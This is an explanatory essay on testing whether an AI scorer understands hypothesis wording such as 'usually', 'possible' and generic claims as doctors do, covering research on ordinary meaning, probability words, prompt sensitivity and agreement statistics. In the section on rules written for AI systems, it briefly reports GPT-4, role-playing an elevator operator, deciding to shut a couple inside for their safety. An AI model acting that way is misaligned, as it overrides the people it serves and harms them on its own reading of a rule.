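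Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked people to judge specific cases, which is closer to what a checker needs. American courts often interpret a law by the ordinary meaning of its words, and a standard example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Tobia asked 96 judges, 232 law students and 201 laypeople about 25 things, from buses to zip lines. About half of each group said that a canoe is a vehicle, and skateboards also divided people. The three groups' percentages were very similar throughout, so legal training had not settled the hard cases. But only about a third of the judges, some 30 people, answered the plain question about vehicles. With so few, the true share of judges who would call a canoe a vehicle could easily be a third or two-thirds.

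The other participants worked from information they were given instead of their own understanding of the word. Some saw a dictionary definition of "vehicle", "a means of carrying or transporting something", with the made-up word "ailac" in place of "vehicle". Others saw the words that most often appear near "vehicle" in a large collection of news text, with the same replacement. Both groups then decided which of the 25 things were ailacs. Nearly everyone who had the definition accepted canoes, bicycles and aeroplanes, and nearly everyone who had the news data rejected them.

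Tobia counted how often each substitute led people to a different verdict from that of ordinary users. If a thing counts as a vehicle when more than half of ordinary users say so, the dictionary and the news data each misled the judges about 30 per cent of the time. If it counts only when 90 per cent say so, the dictionary's error rate rises to 51 per cent and the news data's falls to 21 per cent. Another experiment, with 2,835 laypeople and ten words, including "weapon", "furniture" and "labor", also found large errors. Looking up "usually" or counting its uses is therefore a poor replacement for asking the doctors, and the same caution applies to asking a language model what a legal term ordinarily means.

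### Words for probability

Hypotheses often contain words for probability, which intelligence agencies worried about long before language models existed. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) describes a CIA briefing officer who says that a photograph shows a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, and that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. The officer adds that the country could easily extend it into a base for its strategic forces, and "it is possible that they will." Anyone with the photograph can measure the runway, but how listeners understand the other two statements depends on what they take "almost certainly" and "possible" to mean. Kent wanted analysts to use a few such expressions consistently, with fixed odds. According to the CIA's later introduction to the essay, his attempt to put numbers on these judgements did not prevail.

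Readers inside the agency did not all agree on what estimative expressions meant either. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people understood them and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about the others.

"Possible" is the most ambiguous of these expressions. The statisticians Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions and found that people gave "possible" an average value of about 37 per cent, but the answers clustered near zero and near 50. Some people apparently use the word for anything that is not ruled out, and others for something that has a fair chance. A checker who collected only averages would attribute to her readers a meaning that few of them hold.

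In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thinks it is. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The researchers picked statements that nobody could check, so that people would report what the word conveyed rather than what they believed about the boss. Each person saw 14 expressions of uncertainty twice, with different statements.

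Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the share of human answers that matched it exactly. The highest possible average score, from always giving the most popular value for each expression, is 27.6 per cent, and a typical individual scored 17.6. Both figures look low because there are 21 options and an answer of 80 gets no credit for being close to 85. A model's score should be compared with these figures rather than with 100 per cent, so a model that scores 25 per cent is doing nearly as well as possible.

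### The same words given to models

Seven of the ten models that Belem and colleagues tested scored significantly higher than the typical person. Google's Gemini scored 25.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 24.4. On each expression, GPT-4's average answer was about 4.6 points from the human average, compared with 8.9 for an individual person. High scores would be expected from a model that repeatedly gives the popular answer, and the models' answers did vary much less than people's. A high score therefore shows that the model's reading is common, but a particular doctor may still read the expression differently.

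Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, repeated the exercise with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used the figures from Mosteller and Youtz as the human standard. They asked each model ten times for the value of each of 11 bare expressions. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people do, but rated most other words somewhat higher. The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average. That is 14 points above the human average but very close to one of the two human clusters, so the models seem to use the word as that group of people does.

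An upward shift means that when a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient will tend to infer a lower probability than the model attaches to the word. Petridis and colleagues found signs that the shift is about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but they call this suggestive because the difference disappeared when the models had to explain their answers. The human figures are decades old, and people may now use some of these words differently.

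The researchers also tested whether models were self-consistent. They gave a model a number, asked for a word that expressed it, and later asked the model what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, missed by 27.7, which is worse than the average miss of 25 from answering 50 every time. A checker cannot compare such a model's reading of a word with anyone else's, because that reading is hardly stable.

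A model can also interpret a word as people do but use it differently. Belem and colleagues found that GPT-4o interprets words for probability much as people do, with an average error of 5.6 points. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how GPT-4o used such words about its own answers, giving each expression the value that best predicted whether an answer containing it was correct. On a set of science questions, "almost certain" came out at 0.68, against 0.92 for people, "very likely" at 0.36, against 0.85, and "likely" at zero. These values should be treated with caution, because three quite different phrases have exactly the same value of 0.355, which suggests that the method had little data on each. Still, if one model both writes a hypothesis and scores it, the checker cannot assume that "very likely" means the same in both tasks.

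Belem and colleagues also found that a model's own opinion can affect how it reads someone else's words. They replaced the statements about Maria's boss with general knowledge, half of it true and half false, and again asked how sure the speaker was. The right answer depends only on the word the speaker used. Six of the best models still gave values averaging 7 points lower when the statement was false, and the difference reached 49.5 points for "possible". People showed a much smaller difference. With 400 more statements, the models' differences ranged from about 6 to 17 points, except in one small model, which showed no significant difference.

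This is a serious fault in a scorer because it counts the prior twice. Suppose the evidence includes a specialist's remark that the drug "probably" helps. A model that already thinks the drug is likely to work would interpret the remark as more confident than a model that thinks it unlikely, and would then combine that stronger evidence with its favourable prior. Bengio and colleagues' design keeps "someone claimed X" separate from "X", but the separation fails if the probability the model gives X affects how it interprets the claim.

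All ten of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues used newer ones but asked about words on their own, with no statement to believe or disbelieve, so their results don't answer this question. A checker can test the current scorer by putting the same word into statements that the model accepts, statements that it rejects and statements that it has no way of knowing about, then comparing the values. She should also try the same statements on her readers, since their beliefs can affect their answers somewhat too.

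### Choosing whose reading counts

Experts and the public sometimes understand the same sentence differently. To a statistician, "the drug produced a significant improvement" means roughly that such a result would be improbable if the drug did nothing. Many patients will take it to mean that the improvement was large. If the drug's effect is tiny, a very large trial could show that the statistician's reading is almost certainly true and the patients' reading almost certainly false.

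Lawyers have argued over a similar choice for years. McGinnis and Rappaport (2024), in *What Is Original Public Meaning?*, ask whether the public meaning of a legal text is its meaning to the ordinary public or to people who know the law. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse contrast the assumptions of the lawmakers who write a statute with those of ordinary people who read it. They surveyed 4,500 Americans to find out which rules of interpretation ordinary readers' understanding supports. Grove (2022), in *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"*, objects to treating this mainly as a question for surveys, because "ordinary meaning" can be a legal concept and not simply a fact about what people think.

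Grove's objection has force in law, where a court must reach one ruling that binds everybody. A reported probability only needs to inform the people who receive it. If a patient will decide on treatment after reading the probability that a drug "usually works", whether that figure misleads her depends on what she understands by those words, even if every pharmacologist would understand them differently.

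Some readers defer to experts on what a word means. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* argues for a presumption that a law's words carry their legal meaning, partly because laypeople often take them that way. Likewise, a patient who reads about a "significant improvement" may take "significant" to mean whatever doctors mean by it, but still act as though the improvement were large. The checker should ask such readers what they would do or expect if the sentence were true, as well as what they think it means.

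When two groups rely on one report, the simplest remedy is to give each group a probability for its own reading. If half the doctors should have a posterior of 0.71 and the other half 0.41, reporting the average, 0.56, would give all of them a wrong number. Another remedy is to replace "usually" with a number, as in "the drug works in at least 80 of every 100 patients". The new sentence needs its own test, because readers may still disagree about "works", for example over whether to count a patient whose symptoms eased for a week.

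Before seeing the scorer's answers, the checker should choose the reference readers and decide what share of them must agree for a verdict to count as theirs. The cutoff can matter a lot. With Tobia's judges, moving it from 50 to 90 per cent raised the dictionary's error rate from 30 to 51 per cent. A checker who chose afterwards could usually find a group and a cutoff that made the scorer look good.

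## Finding out how the model takes the hypothesis

Once the checker has a set of cases, the doctors' verdicts on them and a rule for what counts as agreement, she can give the same cases to the scorer. This is slower than asking the scorer what it takes "usually" to mean, but a good explanation is much weaker evidence of how a language model will handle the next case than of how a person will. A doctor who explains that "usually" means at least four times in five will mostly go on to use the word that way, so asking a doctor would often be enough.

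### Four uses of one term

A model can define a term, classify cases by it, produce examples of it and score evidence with it. For "the drug usually works", the checker would ask:

- what "usually" means in the sentence
- whether the sentence is true of a drug that works in 70 of every 100 patients
- for a description of a drug that fits the sentence
- for the probability of each possible number of successes in 20 patients if the sentence is true

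Each answer is evidence of where the model puts the threshold. For the scoring question, the checker can multiply each number of successes by its probability and add up the results to get the model's expected number of successes. This is 15 if success rates are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and 18 if they are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 with most of the weight on high rates could also produce 18, so she should check the probabilities of low counts too, because a drug that works at least 80 per cent of the time almost never fails in half of 20 patients.

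Suppose a model defines "usually" as "more than half the time" and accepts the drug that works in 70 of 100 patients. Its own example is a drug that works in 85 of 100. Its 21 probabilities, however, give an expected count of 18 and leave almost nothing for the low counts. The definition and the verdict fit the loose reading, the probabilities fit the strict one, and the example fits both. The posterior depends only on the probabilities, but if the report prints the definition beside it, the doctor will assume that one is based on the other.

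The checker learned least from the example, because a typical case of "usually" satisfies almost any threshold. She would learn more by asking for the weakest drug that still counts.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured how often models define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

They argue that a few exam questions can show that a student understands haiku, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways, and each leads to consistent mistakes. Someone who thinks the syllables go 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If a model's misunderstandings don't follow human patterns, it can answer the same questions correctly and still fail on the next poem.

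The researchers chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each one and judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they tested its use of the concept by asking it to say whether an example was a true instance, produce an instance under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not qualify.

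Models got 40 per cent of the production questions and 40 per cent of the editing questions wrong. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1. Guessing gets half the answers wrong, so models got about 27 per cent of the classification questions wrong.

In another test, the researchers asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an instance of that concept. The last column of the table shows how often the model contradicted itself, again scaled so that guessing gives 1.

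| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing | Self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, while GPT-4o did so constantly, but the two models misapplied the concepts about equally often. A checker who tested only for consistency would therefore have missed DeepSeek-R1's mistakes in applying them.

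The failure rates may overstate the problem somewhat. People might fail these questions too, and Mancoridis and colleagues responded to that worry by showing examples of the models' errors but did not give a human score. Some of the labels also depend on judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) interprets the same results differently. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that "out" does not rhyme with "soft". Mancoridis and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding. The 2026 paper suggests that the model may have the separate abilities without the coordination between them that people have. It adds that behaviour alone can't show whether the relevant machinery is missing, idle,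 misapplied or overridden. A checker doesn't have to settle which account is right, because on either one a model can define a hypothesis well and still score evidence badly. Neither the definition nor Mancoridis and colleagues' tests show how well a model scores evidence, so the checker has to test that directly.

### Proposing a rule and applying it

A system that writes its own hypotheses has a similar problem, because the model that proposes a rule may be unable to follow it. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, found this with GPT-4. They showed it a few examples and asked it to propose rules explaining them. An ordinary program written for the task applied each rule to the examples, picked the best rule and returned that rule's mistakes to GPT-4 for revision.

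One task was to translate commands made of invented words into sequences of colours, after seeing 14 examples. GPT-4 had up to three rounds to propose rules, with five proposals in each. The program applied GPT-4's rules to new commands and got every answer right in 85 per cent of attempts. When GPT-4 applied the same rules itself, that figure fell almost to zero.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, ran a broader version of this test on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The usual test asks for one new output grid. Beger and colleagues also asked each model to write the rule as a program, judge whether five new pairs followed it, make up a pair, repair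 a faulty pair, and find a possible input for a given output.

The five models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles on the usual test, but passed all five other tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent. Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every task, since a model with an independent 90 per cent chance on each would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. The ranking also changed. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the usual test but passed all five tasks almost twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

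The researchers also compared the models' programs with their other answers. When a program had passed the puzzle's original examples but the model's answer on another task was wrong, the program matched that answer only 21.1 per cent of the time. Beger and colleagues treat this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But the figure is bound to be low, since a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The matching cases are arguably more interesting. In those cases the program fitted all the original examples but gave the same wrong answer as the model, so the model was consistent but had understood the puzzle differently from what was intended.

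*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes one such case. The puzzle depended on which of several overlapping shapes lay at the bottom of a stack. Claude Sonnet 4 instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This rule works for every example and would also work for the other test grids of the same puzzle, but it would fail on a similar puzzle where the bottom shape was mostly visible.

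### Contested wording in law

Unlike puzzles, many hypotheses have no intended answer. The closest case in research on models is disputed legal wording. In 2024 the American judge Kevin Newsom considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", the only work the contractor's insurance covered. He asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word and then whether installing the trampoline counted, and it answered yes.

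Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, put the same two questions to GPT-3.5 and got a very similar definition but the opposite verdict. The definition's wording had a large effect on the verdict. Ending its list of examples with "or other elements" instead of "or other features" raised the ratio of yes to no by 71 per cent, and including the phrase "ordinary meaning" lowered it by 30 per cent. No reader would think these changes altered what "landscaping" means.

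They found the same instability in a dispute over a prenuptial agreement, where the outcome depended on which of two divorce filings ended the marriage. One OpenAI model favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1, and a later version favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. When the researchers presented the filings as options A and B, GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of 91 per cent whichever filing it contained. Companies have since replaced these models. The experiments also tested only whether the models' answers were stable, not whether they matched those of ordinary readers.

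Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) had also shown, on two legal scenarios, that small edits to a prompt could change a model's verdict. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues, including Waldon and Schneider, extended the test to 138 insurance disputes and compared the models' verdicts with people's. More than 1,300 Americans had already judged these disputes, about 30 for each. The researchers put every dispute to 15 models in nine phrasings. Some phrasings swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some asked whether the customer was not covered, and others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement.

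In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, at least one of the nine phrasings produced the opposite verdict from the others. Because one differing verdict is enough to count, this figure makes the best model look less consistent than it is. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 of the 138 disputes. Across all the models, many of the slips came from phrasings with a negation or the word "disagree", which confuse people too. But three small models gave the same verdict on every dispute, whatever the facts.

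GPT-4 came closest to the human verdicts. With a cutoff fitted to the human data, its probabilities matched the majority 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". In one case it got wrong, an artist's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor, and the policy covered escaping water. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17 per cent of people agreed. Judges had argued that the amount of text a model is trained on makes it a good guide to ordinary usage, so Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the basic stages. The result counts against that argument, but it doesn't show how well current models do.

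*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes there is one correct answer. If readers disagree about the meaning, a single answer hides the disagreement, even when it accurately reflects how one side reads the word.

Graders of a Thai bar exam split in this way. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers. Where the grading regulations were silent, the examiners disagreed about whether a missing citation only lowered the mark within a grade band or determined the band itself. Both readings were internally consistent. Of the 26 models, 22 graded at or near the level of the two examiners in the majority, and none consistently followed the third examiner's reading. Choosing the model that agreed best with the whole panel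 would therefore mean getting the majority's reading. If 60 per cent of doctors read "usually" loosely and 40 per cent read it strictly, a scorer chosen this way will probably produce a number that doesn't apply to the strict 40 per cent.

### Rules written for AI systems

Developers now write rules for AI systems in ordinary language, and models have to interpret these too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4 playing an elevator operator bound by Asimov's rule against letting humans come to harm. After hearing that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, the model decided to shut a couple inside the elevator for their own safety. One reading of "harm" supports that decision, but few people would read the word that way.

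In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues at Princeton University had a panel of models judge whether responses complied with written rules, using 5,000 real-world scenarios. For 20 of the 56 rules, the panel lacked consensus on more than half of the scenarios. The researchers then tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to rewrite ambiguous rules, as an agency does when it issues detailed regulations under a vague statute. The second was to tell the models how to interpret a rule, as courts do with their standard principles. Both made the panel significantly more consistent.

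A checker can use this method to find unclear sentences cheaply. If several models disagree about a hypothesis, its wording probably needs work before she recruits any doctors. However, the Princeton team measured agreement among models and did not ask human judges to apply the same rules. After a rewrite, every model may agree on a reading that the public doesn't share.

### The tests, in order

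The checker should first measure how much the scorer's verdicts vary when the input stays the same. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 questions from real cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, to zero, but the models still sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question. If a scorer changes its verdict in one repetition out of ten, a similar rate of change between two phrasings is not evidence that the wording made a difference.

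The main test is then to collect verdicts on shared cases. The scorer gets the same descriptions of drugs as the doctors did, each in a fresh conversation so that the wording of one answer can't influence the next. The checker should ask whether the sentence is true of the drug, rather than whether doctors would say so, a distinction Bengio and colleagues make in their design. The checker should also ask for likelihoods, since verdicts can match even when the weights differ. Even if the scorer and the doctors agree on every shared case, they may disagree on unfamiliar ones, as with the overlapping shapes.

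The next test uses paraphrase and translation. The checker rewrites the hypothesis, for example as "in most patients, the drug works", and looks for changes in the likelihoods. She should also rewrite the evidence, because "14 of 20 recovered" and "6 of 20 did not recover" report the same result. A scorer that relies on token probabilities can fail this test badly, as in Levy and colleagues' text game, where accuracy on growing things fell to zero after a rewording. The doctors have to confirm that the paraphrases mean the same to them, or the checker will blame the scorer for a real difference in meaning. Translation needs even more care, because the nearest French expression for "usually" may suggest a slightly different rate to French doctors. A scorer that passes gives stable answers, but its threshold for "usually" may still be wrong.

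Contradiction and entailment checks compare logically related answers. The probability that the drug usually works and the probability that this is false should add up to 1. "The drug works in at least 80 of every 100 patients" entails "the drug works in more than half of patients", so the first sentence can't be more probable than the second. The scorer's probabilities for all 21 possible results of the trial should also add up to 1, whichever reading it uses. These checks test coherence, and a scorer can pass them all with a threshold of either 0.5 or 0.8.

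One question of this kind that does separate the two readings is whether "the drug usually works" and "the drug works in 60 of every 100 patients" could both be true. They could on the loose reading but not on the strict one.

A minimal pair is two items that differ in one detail. The detail may be one that should change the answer, as when a drug's success rate goes from 75 to 85 per cent and the doctors' verdict changes, or one that shouldn't, as when only the drug's name changes. In the divorce case, Grimmelmann and colleagues found that a detail of the second kind affected GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The model immediately committed to the second filing 18 per cent of the time when a husband called Mark was paying his wife Jennie, and 49 per cent of the time when they swapped roles.

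*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) used altered definitions in a similar way. One definition described a standby component that takes over when the primary component fails, and the altered version omitted that the failure must be in the primary component. Every model tested missed 69 of the altered definitions. In 78 cases, both of the models that reason at length before answering accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model had rejected. Sometimes a model mentioned the flaw in its reasoning and still accepted the definition. The paper suggests that familiarity with a well-known definition overrode the analysis. The same could happen with a familiar medical claim, so the checker should include some pairs about invented drugs. Minimal pairs only show whether the model is sensitive to the details she thought to change.

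The last test, counterfactual simulatability, measures whether a person who has read the model's explanation can predict its next answer. The scorer gives a verdict on one drug and explains it. One group of doctors reads the explanation and predicts the scorer's verdict on a drug with a different success rate, and the checker then runs the scorer on that drug to compare. A second group makes the same predictions without the explanation. If the first group does no better, the explanation gave them no information about the scorer beyond what they had already assumed.

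The doctor can succeed without sharing the scorer's reading. If she uses 0.8, she may learn from the explanation that the scorer uses 0.5 and predict every verdict correctly. She then knows that the posterior isn't about her own version of the sentence, which is useful in itself. But an explanation that lets her predict verdicts on drugs may not let her predict likelihoods, so she should also predict some of the scoring, such as which of two trial results the scorer will treat as more probable.

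### How many cases, and how to count agreement

If the scorer and the doctors disagree on a share d of all cases, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n random cases is (1 − d)ⁿ. The checker can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of d for which this chance is below 5 per cent. For 300 cases the limit is

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

or about 1 per cent. The limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases. A single disagreement in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. These figures assume that the cases are independent. Three hundred descriptions made from ten templates, with only the drug's name changed, are closer to ten cases.

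Percentage agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the scorer and a doctor judge the same 100 drugs, each says that 90 of them "usually work", and they agree on 90 drugs.

| | Doctor says yes | Doctor says no |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer says yes | 85 | 5 |
| Scorer says no | 5 | 5 |

If each had said yes to 90 per cent of the drugs at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, takes the agreement above this chance level and divides it by the most there could have been:

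kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The value is low because they agree on only five of the 15 drugs that at least one of them rejected. If each had said yes to only half the drugs, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Models that gave the same verdict in every insurance dispute have a kappa of zero, although always saying "covered" agrees with the majority 61 per cent of the time.

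With 100 cases, a kappa of 0.44 is also imprecise (the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.1 to 0.8), so the checker should report the four counts as well. She should also compute kappa between pairs of doctors on the same drugs, since disagreement among doctors limits how closely any scorer can match them.

### Why borderline cases tell more

The bound of 1 per cent holds for random cases, but testing on them is a slow way to learn what a scorer means by a word. Suppose that only 40 of 1,000 drugs have success rates between 50 and 80 per cent. If a scorer applies the word to drugs with success rates above 50 per cent, and a doctor only to those above 80 per cent, they will agree about the other 960. In a random sample of 100 drugs they would disagree on about four, and those disagreements could be mistaken for carelessness.

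The Bayes factor shows why a borderline drug is more informative. The checker is weighing whether the scorer reads "usually" loosely or strictly. If the scorer answers in line with its reading 90 per cent of the time, a yes to a drug that works in 95 per cent of patients has a probability of 0.9 under either reading, so the Bayes factor is 1 and she learns nothing. A yes to a drug that works in 70 per cent of patients has a probability of 0.9 under the loose reading and 0.1 under the strict one, which gives a Bayes factor of 9. Two such answers, about different drugs, give 81.

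She can find a threshold quickly by always testing the middle of the range still in doubt. If the scorer accepts 50 per cent as "usually", the threshold is at or below 50, and she tries 25 next. Seven answers narrow a range of 100 percentage points to less than one. If she tested success rates at random, she would need about 200 cases to do as well. The method assumes that there is a single threshold and that the scorer answers consistently, so she should repeat the questions near the threshold and add a few random ones in case the scorer accepts 60 and 80 per cent but rejects 70.

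For a hypothesis that contains no number, such as "the two drugs have a similar effect", the checker has to write the borderline cases herself, and cases that people got wrong are a good source. Beger and colleagues tested the models with several kinds of faulty pairs for 50 new puzzles. Some came from people who had misunderstood a puzzle or invented a plausible mistake, and others from programs that altered a correct pair. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted 47 per cent of the human mistakes and at most 3 per cent of any automatic kind. The other four models accepted 60 to 71 per cent of the human mistakes. A few examples rarely determine a single rule, so some of these pairs may follow a different rule that fits the examples equally well. Such a pair is as useful to the checker as a plain mistake, because she may learn from it a reading of the sentence she had not considered.

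Using different kinds of task also helps, though less. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tasks. Giving it each task once exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent for giving it one typical task five times. The difference almost disappeared without the task of making up new pairs. Using new cases had a larger effect. In another experiment on 20 such puzzles, GPT-5.4 failed at least one of ten new sets of questions on 15 of the puzzles.

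Only the random cases can support an overall rate such as the 1 per cent bound. For the borderline cases, the checker should report the scorer's estimated threshold beside the doctors' thresholds.

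## Separating what a sentence says from what readers infer

Suppose an AI system reports the hypothesis "some patients improved". A doctor who reads it will probably conclude that others did not, although the sentence would still be true if every patient had improved. A scorer that considers only the literal meaning allows for that possibility. The doctor may not mention the difference, because she makes the inference so quickly that it feels like part of the sentence.

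### Literal content, speaker's meaning and implicature

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words state. The literal content of a sentence is what follows from its words and grammar. The speaker's meaning is what the speaker wants the hearer to understand. An implicature is something the hearer infers from the utterance but the words do not state.

Grice argued that hearers expect speakers to cooperate by being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the conversation requires. A hearer told that "some patients improved" concludes that not all did, because a cooperative speaker who knew that all had improved would have said "all".

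According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Some athletes smoke" normally implies that not all athletes do, though a speaker can use the sentence without implying this, or cancel the implicature by adding "Indeed, all do". Barb's remark "I have to work" implies that she will miss a party only when it answers a question about the party. A checker can test whether an inference is an implicature by adding a clause that denies it. "Some patients improved, and in fact all of them did" makes sense, so "not all" is an implicature. "Some patients improved, and in fact none did" is a contradiction, so "at least one" is part of the literal content.

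The inference from "some" to "not all" assumes a well-informed speaker. An AI system that writes "some patients will improve" before a trial cannot know that others won't, so a doctor reading the sentence has no good reason to infer it. She may still do so, especially if the report prints the hypothesis next to the results.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this reasoning into a calculation, now called the Rational Speech Acts model. It has three steps, where m is a situation, u is an utterance and P(m) is the prior probability of m. The sign ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1.

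Literal listener: L₀(m | u) ∝ P(m) if u is true in m, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: S₁(u | m) ∝ L₀(m | u)^α

Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

The literal listener only rules out situations in which the utterance is false. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right situation, and the pragmatic listener infers the situation from the speaker's choice. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) explains that the number α sets how strongly the speaker favours the more informative utterance. Full versions of the model also penalise long utterances, but that makes no difference here.

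Suppose that the only situations are "some but not all improved" and "all improved", each with a prior of 0.5, and that the speaker can use only "some" or "all". With α at 1, the three steps give:

| | Some but not all improved | All improved |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the speaker uses "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "some" | 0.75 | 0.25 |

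If all the patients improved, "all" would make the literal listener certain of it, while "some" would leave her at 0.5. The speaker therefore prefers "all" by two to one and says "some" with probability 1/3. On hearing "some", the pragmatic listener divides 1 by 1 + 1/3 and gets a probability of 0.75 that not all the patients improved.

The result depends on the assumptions. With α at 4, the pragmatic listener's belief that the drug failed for somebody reaches 0.94. If she already believes, with probability 0.9, that the drug works for everyone, hearing "some" raises her belief that it failed for somebody only from 0.1 to 0.19. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the literal listener has no clear place in Grice's account, since real speakers do not address people who understand only literal meaning. A checker still has reason to keep this listener in the model, because a scorer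 may read sentences literally.

Suppose that all 20 patients improve. If the two situations are equally likely, this result has a likelihood of 0.5 on the literal reading, so the scorer keeps the hypothesis. If the doctor reads the sentence as "some but not all", the likelihood is zero and the result refutes the hypothesis, whatever her prior. The scorer could report a posterior close to 1 for a sentence she considers false.

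The readings also differ when only some of the patients improve. That outcome has a likelihood of 1 on the doctor's reading and 0.5 on the scorer's, so the scorer understates the support for the doctor's version of the hypothesis by a factor of two.

### Generalisations without a quantifier

People disagree about what "the drug helps patients" literally says, which makes it harder to handle than "some patients improved". Linguists call such a sentence a generic, meaning a generalisation without a word such as "some", "most" or "all". *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* points out that "birds lay eggs" is accepted as true although no male bird lays any. *Generics and Alternatives* proposes that the acceptability of a generic depends on how much more common the property is in the group than in the alternatives. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients on one drug recover, against 5 per cent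 of other patients, and that 90 per cent recover on a second drug, against 88 per cent of others. By this rule, "patients on the drug recover" suits the first drug better, even though most of its patients do not recover.

In three experiments, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024, *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*) found that people accept a generic sentence more readily when it describes something dangerous, although the effect was smaller than earlier work had suggested. Readers may therefore accept "the drug causes seizures" on fewer cases than they would need for "the drug causes drowsiness".

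*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models interpret research conclusions. It used 18 conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", each written as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). On a five-point scale, 432 people rated how widely each one applied, from only the people studied to all people. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

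Psychologists rated the generic versions 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher, so a biomedical researcher and DeepSeek would differ by about one point on the same sentence. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may mix what the sentence means with how far the raters believe the finding. Even so, a scorer that reads generics broadly could reject "the drug helps patients" because the drug fails in one age group, while a specialist who never expected it to work there would keep the hypothesis.

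### "Linked to", "if" and "no evidence of"

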